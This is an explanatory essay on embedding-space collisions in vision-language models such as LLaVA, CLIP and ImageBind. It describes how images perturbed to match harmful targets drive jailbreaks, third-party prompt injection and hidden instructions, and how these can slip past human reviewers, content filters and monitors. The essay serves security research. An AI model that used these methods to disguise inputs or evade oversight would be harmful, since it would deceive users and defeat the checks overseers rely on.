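# Embedding-space equivalence as a threat model for AI oversight

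## When are two inputs the same to a model?

When an AI model accepts images or sound, one part of it, the encoder, turns each file into a list of numbers called an embedding. The rest of the model works only from the embedding, so two files with the same embedding are the same input to everything after the encoder, however different they look or sound to a person. An embedding collision is a pair of inputs that a person would tell apart but that have the same or nearly the same embedding in a given model.

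Some collisions are accidental, but an attacker can also create one deliberately by adjusting a harmless photo until its embedding is close to that of a harmful picture. The model then responds as if it had been given the harmful picture, while anyone who opens the file sees a harmless one. This is a problem for the people and programs that check an AI system's inputs. How large a problem depends partly on what "the same input" means, and the phrase covers at least three relations.

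### From a photo to an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides the design into an image encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects the two.

Suppose someone uploads a phone photo of a dog and asks a model which breed it is. The file is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Before the model processes the photo, software resizes the grid. All the multimodal models tested in *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 150,528 numbers whatever the original size. Other models use larger grids. The model therefore receives a somewhat different image from the one a person sees when opening the original file.

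The encoder then cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, updates these lists layer by layer, so that the numbers for the patch with the dog's ear come to depend on the other patches too. The encoder outputs one list per patch. Many encoders also produce a pooled embedding, a single list that summarises the whole image. In ImageBind, a model from Meta that Salman and colleagues used, the pooled embedding has 1,024 numbers.

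The language model cannot use the patch lists directly because they differ in length from the lists it uses to represent words, so a projection layer converts them. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), this layer is a single matrix W. If Z is the encoder's output for an image, the language model receives H = W·Z, a series of lists that are each as long as its word lists. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder in LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, turns one image into 576 lists of 1,024 numbers, and the projection layer turns each of them into a list of 5,120. The language model receives nothing else from the image. The 576 lists are placed in a row with the lists for the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole row, a word or part of a word at a time.

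LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only the matrix W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. In the second, they adjusted W and the language model together. They never changed the encoder, which they took from an earlier model, CLIP. This matters for security because anyone who downloads CLIP's published encoder has an exact copy of LLaVA's.

### How CLIP puts pictures and captions in one space

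CLIP's training also makes closeness between its embeddings meaningful. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to identify which text belongs to which image.

Each step of training uses a batch of N image–text pairs. There are N × N ways to combine an image from the batch with a text from it. N of these combinations are real, and the other N² − N are false. To compare an image embedding u with a text embedding v, CLIP uses their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between image i and text j. CLIP converts the similarities into probabilities:

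p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

The sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and τ, which is also learned, sets how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best match. The penalty for image i is −log p(i | i), so it shrinks as the true caption's probability rises. The same calculation runs from texts to images, and training lowers the average of the two. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so training pushed every image closer to its own caption than to 32,767 others.

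CLIP's contrastive training produces a joint embedding space, which holds the embeddings of both images and texts. A photo of a dog has an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". CLIP can therefore sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained on by embedding the category names and choosing the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

Radford and colleagues first trained the model to predict the exact words of each caption, then switched to matching images with whole captions because it was far more efficient. But an encoder that only has to match captions gains little from representing details that captions usually leave out, such as which way a dog is facing.

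### Same to a person, same embedding, same response

Two inputs are the same to a person who cannot tell them apart in ordinary conditions. They have the same embedding when the encoder f gives f(x) = f(y). Experiments mostly rely on an approximate version, in which the distance ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ is small or the cosine similarity is close to 1. Two inputs are behaviourally equivalent when the model responds to both in the same way, given the same accompanying text. These relations are easy to confuse, but a dog photo is enough to show that they differ.

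Two images can look the same to a person but have different embeddings and get different responses from a model. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) showed this with ImageBind in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. They made small changes to the pixels of several photos, chosen to push each photo's embedding towards that of an unrelated picture. The altered photos looked identical to the originals but had very different embeddings, and the unmodified model put each one in the class of the picture its embedding now matched.

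A person can easily tell the first photo from one of a similar dog facing right, yet CLIP may give the two almost the same pooled embedding. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ordinary, unaltered images for such pairs, keeping those whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. From 150 pairs they wrote 300 simple questions, such as whether the dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly on average. A model scored only if it got both questions of a pair right, so guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat that. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may well do better. Because the images were unaltered, the results show that approximate collisions of this sort can occur without an attacker.

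Two images with closely matching pooled embeddings can still get different responses. CLIP chooses a caption by comparing one list of numbers per image, while a model built like LLaVA-1.5 receives all 576 patch lists, which may well record which end of the dog the head is on. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports that models sharing CLIP's encoder can answer questions about an image on which CLIP itself fails. The two dogs can therefore have nearly the same pooled embedding, look different to a person, and get different, correct answers.

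Finally, the second photo could show a cat instead of a dog. The two photos look different and have different embeddings, but if the question is whether the picture shows an animal, the model answers yes both times. If the question is which animal it shows, the answers differ and the photos are no longer behaviourally equivalent. Behavioural equivalence always depends on the question, unlike the other two relations.

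If every list that reaches the language model is exactly equal for two images, and the text is equal too, the model always assigns each possible answer the same probability in both cases. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) write in *Jailbreak in Pieces* that LLaVA cannot distinguish their altered images from the harmful pictures they imitate, since it processes only CLIP's output. This is correct for exact matches, but they report matches that are extremely close and often perfect. When a match is not perfect, the conclusion is probably right, but it still needs to be tested against the model's actual answers. Also, if x is close to y and y is close to z, x and z may not be close, so only exact equality divides inputs into mathematical equivalence classes. Why an encoder allows such matches between unrelated pictures is a question about its geometry.

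### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard vocabulary published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by these criteria.

Here the attacker controls a file, such as an image, a recording or a document, that a deployed model processes. The attacker cannot change the training data, the model's parameters or the developer's instructions, so this excludes the many attacks that corrupt a model during training. The attacker may be the user, who also writes the text that goes with the file, or a third party who leaves the file where the model will pick it up, such as on a web page, and does not control what the user types. NIST calls these two positions query access and resource control.

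An attacker who needs a file to pass as harmless can change it only so much. Researchers express this limit as a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow to any pixel. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) shows a photo of a military tank altered with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, and describes it as visually indistinguishable from the original. However, the budget is only a proxy for what people notice.

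An attacker can have one of three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate how each pixel affects the final answer. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the responses, as any customer can. Encoder access falls between the two, and it makes collisions a distinct threat because an attacker needs only the encoder to match two embeddings. The encoder is often a small, public part of a large, private system. In the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked, it accounts for between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. In a 72-billion-parameter version of one of those models, the same encoder accounts for 0.9%.

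The usual labels for these grades are white-box, black-box and, for anything in between, gray-box. They are not much help in the encoder-only case, where it is clearer to name the part that the attacker has. Zini and colleagues call this case white-box because they have the entire encoder. Shayegani and colleagues stress that they have only black-box access to the language model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) classify the attack by Shayegani and colleagues as gray-box in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. They consider partial access particularly relevant to multimodal systems, which often join open components to proprietary ones, but only 4 of the 65 studies they tabulate assume it. Another 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest mix several grades.

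The attacker's mildest-sounding goal is misdescription, in which the model gives a false account of what is in the file, as when it described the tank in the example above as "an ambulance". An attacker who only wants the description to be wrong can push the embedding in any direction away from its starting point. To get "an ambulance" in particular, the attacker has to bring the embedding close to that of an ambulance, which is a collision in the full sense. Misdescription harms whoever relies on the description.

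In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues split a forbidden request between text and a picture. The text asks, in vague and innocent words, how to make the item in the picture. The picture looks harmless, but its embedding represents the forbidden item.

In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interests. (NIST also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user injects the instructions, but here prompt injection always means injection by a third party.) The instructions do not have to be legible text. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which an altered image led a model to use tools such as a calendar, although the user had not requested this.

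### What every input check takes for granted

Three kinds of check can guard against the effects of such a file. A human reviewer looks at the image or listens to the recording. A content filter is a separate program that allows or blocks an input or an output. A monitor is a person or another model that watches what an AI system reads and does over time and can raise an alarm.

Each of these checkers assumes that if a file is harmless to it, what the model takes from the file is harmless too. This depends on the checker and the model taking the same meaning from the file. That is a reasonable working assumption for typed text, since both start from the same words. Images and sound, however, are interpreted by two different processes, either a human eye and an encoder or two different encoders, and a collision is a case where the two take different meanings from the same file. This can happen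 without any mistake by the checker, since a reviewer who passes the dog photo is right that it shows a dog.

The assumption can fail at a different point for each check. A reviewer has no access to the embedding. A filter may use a different encoder from the model's, or may read only the text, which is harmless in the split request of Shayegani and colleagues. A monitor often works from a written log, where the tank already appears as an ambulance. If the monitor also examines the image but uses the same encoder as the model, it is likely to mistake the tank for an ambulance too.

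## Why do very different inputs end up with the same embedding?

Some changes to an input that a person would notice at once don't change an encoder's embedding, while others too faint to notice change it a lot. An attacker who wants a photo to have the same embedding as a target picture relies on both. Faint changes to the photo move its embedding to the target's, and the remaining visible differences between the two pictures don't affect the embedding.

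### An encoder small enough to work by hand

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, and the encoder turns them into two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂, 10·x₃)

The inputs A = (5, 5, 0) and B = (9, 1, 0.1) have different embeddings, (10, 0) and (10, 1). Raising A's third value by 0.1 gives A′ = (5, 5, 0.1), which is almost identical to A but has the same embedding as B, (10, 1).

The encoder adds the first two values, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the embedding unchanged. A direction with this property, such as (1, −1, 0), is called a null direction. B is four steps of (1, −1, 0) away from A′. The encoder also multiplies the third value by ten, so a step of 0.1 along (0, 0, 1) moves the embedding by 1. This is a normal direction, meaning one at right angles to all the null directions. The direction (1, 1, 0) is also normal, but a step of length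 0.1 along it moves the embedding by only about 0.14.

The collision depends on both features. Without the null direction, no other input would have B's embedding. If the factor were 1 instead of 10, moving A's embedding to (10, 1) would take a change ten times as large, which a person might notice.

### The same analysis on CLIP and ImageBind

Salman and colleagues applied this reasoning to full-sized encoders in their paper on equivalence structures. To alter a starting photo x₀ so that its embedding matches a target's, they minimised a matching loss:

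L(Δx) = ½‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(x_target)‖²

Here Δx is the change to the photo, and the loss is zero exactly when the two embeddings are equal. The loss doesn't depend on a label or classifier, so any system that works only from the embedding receives the same input for both when the embeddings match. In a joint embedding space, the target could also be the embedding of a sentence rather than a picture.

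To explain why small changes are enough, they approximated the encoder near x₀ by a linear function:

f(x₀ + Δx) ≈ f(x₀) + J·Δx

J is the Jacobian, a table in which each entry is the rate at which one embedding number changes as one pixel value changes. The toy encoder's Jacobian has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and the approximation is exact for that encoder. ImageBind's Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns.

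A null direction is an input change Δx for which J·Δx = 0. J has only 1,024 rows, so at most 1,024 independent directions can affect the embedding, to a first approximation, and at least 149,504 are null. The normal directions differ in how strongly they affect the embedding, and a standard decomposition of J ranks them by a factor called the singular value. The toy encoder's singular values are 10 and √2. For the ImageBind photo whose singular values Salman and colleagues plotted, a few are much larger than the rest.

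The largest singular value also estimates the local Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

‖f(x₀ + Δy) − f(x₀ + Δx)‖ ≤ K·‖Δy − Δx‖

holds for all small changes Δx and Δy. It is a speed limit on the embedding, and for the toy encoder it is 10. Salman and colleagues also measured the speed along particular directions. In 10,000 random null directions the embedding barely moved. The directions that their matching procedure took were about 100 times as sensitive as random directions and about 10,000 times as sensitive as null ones. This helps explain why ordinary camera noise seldom turns a dog into a tiger for a model, although a deliberate change of the same size can.

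The number of pixels also helps the attacker. Suppose that raising any one pixel value from black to full brightness would shift one number in the embedding by 0.001. The attacker could change all 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice. If each change went in the direction that helps, the embedding number would shift by 150,528 × 0.001 ÷ 255, or about 0.59.

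In the experiments, ImageBind classified slightly altered cat photos as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. Altered pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry all had nearly the same embedding as one photo of a boy with a fish, and ImageBind put them in that photo's class. Even an image of random noise could match a chosen target. The procedure also worked on three of CLIP's own encoders, with pooled embeddings of 512 or 768 numbers, and on five other families of vision transformer. Salman and colleagues say they chose their examples at random and got the same result on every image they used, but they don't report a success rate.

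One of their measurements directly supports the linear explanation. As they gradually blended an original photo into its altered version, the embedding moved at a roughly constant rate from the original's embedding to the altered version's, as it would if the encoder were linear over that distance.

They describe the wider input space as a patchwork of large flat pieces. This would be right for a network built from ReLU, a function made of two straight lines, but it only approximates CLIP, whose transformers use a smooth function and attention layers that aren't linear. The null directions of a real encoder also change with the image, whereas in the toy encoder (1, −1, 0) is null everywhere. A single straight line of null changes is therefore unlikely to join an image of a church to one of a boy with a fish. Salman and colleagues had to connect many local pieces, matching the embedding again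 along the way.

### What counting proves

A simpler argument shows that collisions exist without using a Jacobian. A 224-pixel image has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or 1,204,224 bits in total. A pooled embedding of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each has 32,768 bits. There are far more possible images than possible embeddings, so some images must share one. On average, at least 2^1,171,456 images share each possible embedding. This is true of any encoder with an output of that size, regardless of training.

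The counting argument is sound, but it doesn't establish the threat, because nearly all of those images look like static. It cannot show that two recognisable photos share an embedding, or that a small perturbation can give a dog photo the same embedding as a harmful picture. For that, the encoder has to be sensitive in the right directions.

Null directions also don't translate directly into image files. A null direction is a list of real numbers, but an image file stores brightness in whole levels, and the rounding can prevent an exact match. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in the software that resizes an image before the encoder receives it. Shrinking an image discards information, so the resizing step has its own null directions. When the researchers rounded 72 real-valued null patterns to whole levels, none gave an exact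 match, and about 1% of the resized values still differed.

Because resizing software calculates in whole numbers, they then searched directly for null patterns made of whole numbers. This produced 45 pairs of images across three vision-language systems, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, where the two images in each pair have different correct answers. In one pair, a person counts three marks on one image and two on the other. After resizing, the two images are identical to the last bit, so the model can't tell them apart however long it reasons.

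These exact collisions occur in real software, but they only add or remove a detail and don't disguise one scene as another. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resizing set-ups, and 17 allowed the construction, all of them with whole-number shrinking ratios. Ordinary images rarely have a suitable size. Even after the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size, only 48 gave an exact pair, and the marks were clearly legible in 8.

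### Models that keep one list per patch

The counting argument depends on the pooled embedding, and many vision-language models don't use it. Liu and colleagues built the first LLaVA to use a CLIP encoder's separate output for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 256 such patches, and the encoder turns each into 1,024 numbers. That makes 262,144 numbers, more than the image's 150,528 pixel values.

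The same check works for later models. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the embedding sizes of three models before and after the connector, its general name for the projection layer. The table gives the smaller of the two sizes where both are known, and assumes patches of 14 by 14 pixels for the last three models.

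| Model | Pixel values | Fewest numbers passed on | Does counting force null directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, pooled embedding | 150,528 | 1,024 | Yes |
| First LLaVA | 150,528 | 262,144 | No |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 338,688 | 589,824 | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 338,688 | 516,096 | No |
| Idefics2 | 338,688 | 262,144 | Yes |

Idefics2 is a borderline case. Its connector compresses 576 lists of numbers into 64, which together contain fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, so null directions must exist. But at 16 bits each, those numbers can hold about 4.2 million bits, and the pixels take up only 2.7 million, so every real image file could still have a different embedding.

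Null directions can also arise inside an encoder. The first layer of a vision transformer multiplies each patch's pixel values by a fixed matrix. If the output has fewer numbers than the patch has pixel values, some changes to the patch have no effect on the output. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) calculated the number of null directions this creates in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*. A mid-sized transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels turns 3,072 values into 768 numbers, so it has 2,304 null directions per patch. A large one with patches of 16 by 16 has none. LLaVA's encoder turns 588 values into 1,024 numbers, so its dimensions don't guarantee any null directions in this layer.

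A pooled embedding is considerably easier for an attacker to match than the first LLaVA's patch lists. With a pooled embedding, the attacker can adjust 150,528 pixel values to match only 1,024 numbers, so many different changes will work and some are likely to be faint. With the first LLaVA, the attacker must match 262,144 numbers, which is more than the number of pixel values, so in general only the target picture itself matches them all. A photo that still looks like a dog may come close to the target's patch lists, depending on the encoder's sensitivity, but there is generally no reason to expect an exact match. Whether a close match is enough depends on what the language model does with the numbers.

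Some evidence suggests that patch lists are sensitive too. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compares 500 pairs of original and altered photos at each layer of a twelve-layer transformer. Each photo was altered so that its pooled embedding approached that of an unrelated target. In the first three layers, between 80% and 100% of the patch lists kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the originals. The similarity fell gradually over the next six layers and more steeply in the last three, where the pooled embedding also turned towards the target's.

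So a faint change can grow as it passes through the encoder, and the patch lists shift even when the attacker targets only the pooled embedding. But Islam and colleagues compared the patch lists with those of the original dog photo, not the target tiger's, so their results show that the lists moved away from the dog but not that they reached the tiger. The running totals that each layer passes to the next also stayed closer to the original than the results of the separate steps within the layer did.

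The connector may again widen or narrow the gap between two nearly matching embeddings. Li and colleagues took each image's 100 nearest neighbours in the encoder's space and checked how many remained among its nearest 100 after the connector. In LLaVA at most 61.6% did, and in Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth. This reshuffling isn't always harmful, since Qwen2.5-VL's embeddings were much better after the connector than before it for finding other photos of the same bird species. But it makes closeness at the encoder's output uncertain evidence of closeness in what the language model receives.

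Some newer designs give an attacker more numbers to match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL also sends features from intermediate layers of its encoder straight to the language model. If altered photos stay close to their originals until late in the encoder, as in the experiment by Islam and colleagues, those features may still represent the dog. An attacker who has the encoder could try to match those features too, but would have to do so with the same pixels.

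### Which differences training discards

The difference between the input and embedding dimensions sets a minimum on how many directions an encoder must discard, and training largely determines which ones. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue that image classifiers discard much of what people would consider essential. They distinguish excessive sensitivity, where a classifier responds strongly to changes that don't matter for the task, from excessive invariance, where it doesn't respond to changes that do.

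A single altered image can show both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance, depending on which image it is compared with. In the toy example, A′ is nearly identical to A, but their embeddings are far apart, which is excessive sensitivity. A′ also has the same embedding as B despite a large difference between the two images, which is excessive invariance.

Jacobsen and colleagues studied what a classifier discards by building one that discards nothing until the end. Their network is invertible, so it can run backwards from its final numbers to the image that produced them. It sorts images into 1,000 classes using only 1,000 of those numbers as scores, and its error rate of 29.5% is close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network. The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked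 like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores for every class. They found the same failure in an ordinary, non-invertible network, though the scores there matched only approximately.

The unused numbers held so much information about the class that a separate classifier trained on them alone did even better than the original one. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the original classifier's neglect of this information to the usual training penalty, cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, using the others barely lowers the penalty.

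They tested this explanation on handwritten digits by adding one pixel to each image, whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images. With the pixel removed, it got 73.8% wrong, although the digits were as legible as before. The researchers then added a training term that penalises leaving information about the class in the unused numbers. This cut their invertible network's error rate on the images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, so it only partly solved the problem, even on very simple images.

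CLIP's penalty, −log p(i | i), is also a cross-entropy, with the matching caption in place of the label, so the same explanation plausibly applies to CLIP. It fits the pairs of dogs that face opposite ways and have nearly the same pooled embedding. It is still an extrapolation, because Jacobsen and colleagues studied 1,000 class scores and CLIP's embeddings represent much more than a class. Studies of how people judge pairs of images that a model cannot distinguish also need human participants, since a researcher's own eye is a poor substitute.

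### Why typed text is different

An attacker can nudge any of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness level, but a typed prompt can't be changed that finely. It is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible change swaps, adds or removes a whole token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that a standard transformer language model is almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce exactly the same internal state. This state is the list of numbers at the prompt's last token, which the model uses to predict what comes next.

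The proof treats the model's parameters, θ, as the variable. For two different prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the last-token state, and consider

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide where h is zero. The usual parts of a transformer are real-analytic, an especially strong kind of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by describing parameters for which the two states differ. Developers start training from random parameters, which have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. A training step cannot map a region with volume onto a set with none, so the probability of a collision stays zero during training. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result covers all pairs at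 once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

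The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 170,000 bits. The last-token state has 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total. Some pairs of long prompts must therefore share a state, by the same counting argument that applies to images. We can't tell from this argument which pairs do, and nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish.

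The theorem also doesn't rule out behavioural equivalence, since two differently worded questions can have clearly different states and get the same answer. Nor does it cover images that reach a language model through an encoder, because it concerns only sequences of tokens from the vocabulary, and the lists that represent an image can contain almost any numbers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related point that language models are invertible only if the inputs are restricted in a similar way. If arbitrary inputs are allowed, an input can produce nearly the same output as a given text without resembling it.

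Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. A similar theorem for them is conceivable, because the number of possible image files of a given size is also finite. But it would probably not hinder an attacker much, because an altered photo only has to come close enough to the target for the model to give the same answer. The theorem for text rules out exact equality between two states but sets no minimum distance between them.

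## Can a harmless-looking image act as a harmful instruction?

In experiments on open models from 2023, harmless-looking images could supply the forbidden subject of a request, and the models usually answered it. Getting a model to carry out an instruction hidden in an image was much harder. Once the attacker has matched the embeddings, the attack works only if the language model takes the target's meaning from them, acts on it instead of just describing it, and isn't stopped by its safety training.

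### A forbidden subject in an innocent picture

Shayegani and colleagues ran the founding experiment, which split each request between an image and vague text asking about whatever was in it. They attacked LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 using only CLIP's encoder. They chose eight kinds of content that OpenAI prohibited, such as violence and harassment, and made eight images for each. They paired every image with two generic prompts and ran each pair 25 times on each model, for a total of 6,400 queries.

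The target for each image was either a picture of the forbidden item, a picture of written words about it, a picture combining the two, or the embedding that CLIP's text encoder produces for the words. LLaVA gave the forbidden content 87% of the time on average with combined pictures as targets, 85% with either pictures of the item or pictures of words, and 0.7% with text embeddings. LLaMA-Adapter V2 showed the same pattern, with rates of 60% to 63% for the three kinds of picture and 0.6% for text embeddings. Shayegani and colleagues attribute LLaMA-Adapter V2's lower rates to its poorer understanding of images and warn against taking them as a sign of safety.

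Three annotators judged the answers and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The main text describes them as volunteers who didn't see the inputs, but an appendix says the researchers did all the labelling themselves. It is therefore unclear how independent the judgements were.

The attack both splits the request and disguises the picture, and the success rates don't separate the two effects because the results table has no row for undisguised pictures with the same questions. LLaVA might have answered just as readily about an openly harmful picture, in which case the jailbreak would come from weak safety training on images. The collision would then matter mainly because it hides the picture's role from anyone checking the input. It is also uncertain how well it does that, since the researchers set no perturbation budget and didn't test how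 harmless the images looked to other people.

The 87% also depends on the choice of requests. Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Con Instruction*, tried the same attack on five other open models, using a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 23% to 43% of the requests, even though they counted a request as a success if any of five attempts worked. They suggest that many requests lose some of their harmful meaning when an attacker has to split them between a vague sentence and a picture.

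### Supplying content and giving orders

Shayegani and colleagues also ran two tests that they call prompt injection. The table compares these with the jailbreaks, leaving out the text targets. The ranges cover the different kinds of picture, except in the last row, where they cover four instructions.

| Test | What the image hides | What counts as success | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
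| Jailbreak | A forbidden item | The model gives the forbidden content | 85–87% | 60–63% |
| Third-party injection | Content chosen by the attacker | The answer does the user's task and includes that content | 75–81% | 36–42% |
| Direct hidden injection | A written instruction | The model reads the instruction and follows it | 0–21% | 0–3% |

In the third-party test, a user asks for a cover letter, a message about groceries or an email requesting a day off in a conversation that includes an altered image. The attack succeeds if the hidden content appears in what the model writes. This could embarrass or harm the user, but it is closer to misdescribing the image than to obeying a third party, because the model is still doing the user's task and has only taken the wrong material from the image.

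Only the direct test measured whether the models followed instructions. The researchers hid written instructions in images, such as one to speak like a pirate, and asked the models to read the text in the image. LLaVA followed the pirate instruction in 12% of attempts, and in 62% when the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. The rates for an instruction to reveal its initial prompt were only 0% and 3%.

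The researchers suggest that CLIP represents objects better than verbs and abstract words because its training images mostly show objects. They also point to LLaVA's training, which taught it to describe images and to take instructions only from typed text. To check this, they gave the models an undisguised picture of an instruction. The models were likely to read it correctly but much less likely to follow it. An exact collision makes a model respond as it would to the target, so better matching could not have made the models follow a disguised instruction more often than the undisguised one.

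That limit applied only to particular models. In the same paper, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, two commercial chatbots of 2023, followed instructions written as visible text in an image. An attacker's main remaining problem with such a model is hiding the instruction.

### The gap between pictures and words

The near-total failure of text targets is surprising at first, because CLIP's joint embedding space is supposed to put a picture of a thing close to its name. It does so only in a relative sense. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, and researchers call the separation the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on 5,000 images xᵢ and their captions yᵢ as the difference between the two average embeddings:

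Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ

In CLIP, Δ has length 0.82. This is a large separation, since CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 and no two can therefore be more than 2 apart.

Part of the gap exists before training. An untrained encoder puts all its embeddings in a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random starting parameters have different cones. CLIP's training provides little incentive to bring the cones together, because the penalty depends on the probability p(i | i), which compares an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to other captions. The image only has to be closer to its own caption than to the others. If all these similarities fall by the same amount c, the numerator and denominator of p(i | i) both shrink by the factor exp(−c/τ), and the probability stays the same.

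Training can create a gap where none existed. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two identical encoders altered versions of the same handwritten digits. The embeddings overlapped at first, but they separated almost immediately when τ was 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training. Adding image-to-image and text-to-text comparisons to CLIP's training loss reduced its gap without making the model worse at matching images and captions. Future encoders may therefore have a smaller gap, so defenders shouldn't rely on it as a barrier.

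Shayegani and colleagues speculate that an image matched to a text has an embedding far from those of real images, so the language model can't interpret it. This is plausible, since LLaVA's projection layer was trained only on the embeddings of real images. Another reason may be that CLIP's text encoder produces a single embedding for a whole phrase. Matching it determines the image's pooled embedding but not the separate patch embeddings that LLaVA receives.

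### What a match with a text achieves

In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues report matching photos to all 992 short toxic comments in a dataset. They also altered photos of a stop sign, a road junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel so that ImageBind labelled each one "speed limit 70".

Success here meant that ImageBind picked the target as the closest of several candidate texts. An embedding close to the target's almost guarantees this result. The test did not require a language model to interpret the embedding, or to answer or refuse a request.

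*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) examined how such matches affect several tasks. Photos altered with a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255 reached an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to unrelated texts in ImageBind, while ordinary photos had a similarity of only 0.29 to their own correct labels. The modality gap evidently doesn't prevent a match, and an attacker can bring a photo much closer to a false description than it naturally is to a true one.

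ImageBind assigned these photos the attacker's label every time. The researchers also gave the photos' embeddings to an image generator, and a separate classifier put 64% of the resulting pictures in the attacker's class. It put only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photos in the right class, so the generator itself was a source of error.

The researchers found that some tasks need a closer match than others. When they stopped the attack early, at an average similarity to the target of 0.26, ImageBind still assigned the attacker's label to 98% of the images, but the image generator almost never produced the target. When they continued until the similarity was 0.37, the generator produced the target for 38% of the images. For classification, an image's embedding only has to be slightly closer to the target than to the alternatives, while a generator has to construct an output from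 that embedding.

One of the researchers' tests used a language model, PandaGPT, which works from ImageBind's pooled embedding. They altered thermal photos to match the embedding of the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what was in each image. GPT-4o, the judge, found something unsafe in about two-thirds of the descriptions, and in none of those for the original photos. (The paper gives both 64% and 68%.) Text targets can therefore influence a language model that receives the matched embedding directly. Text targets failed on LLaVA, but the researchers asked it for forbidden content instead of a description, so the difference in results also reflects a harder task.

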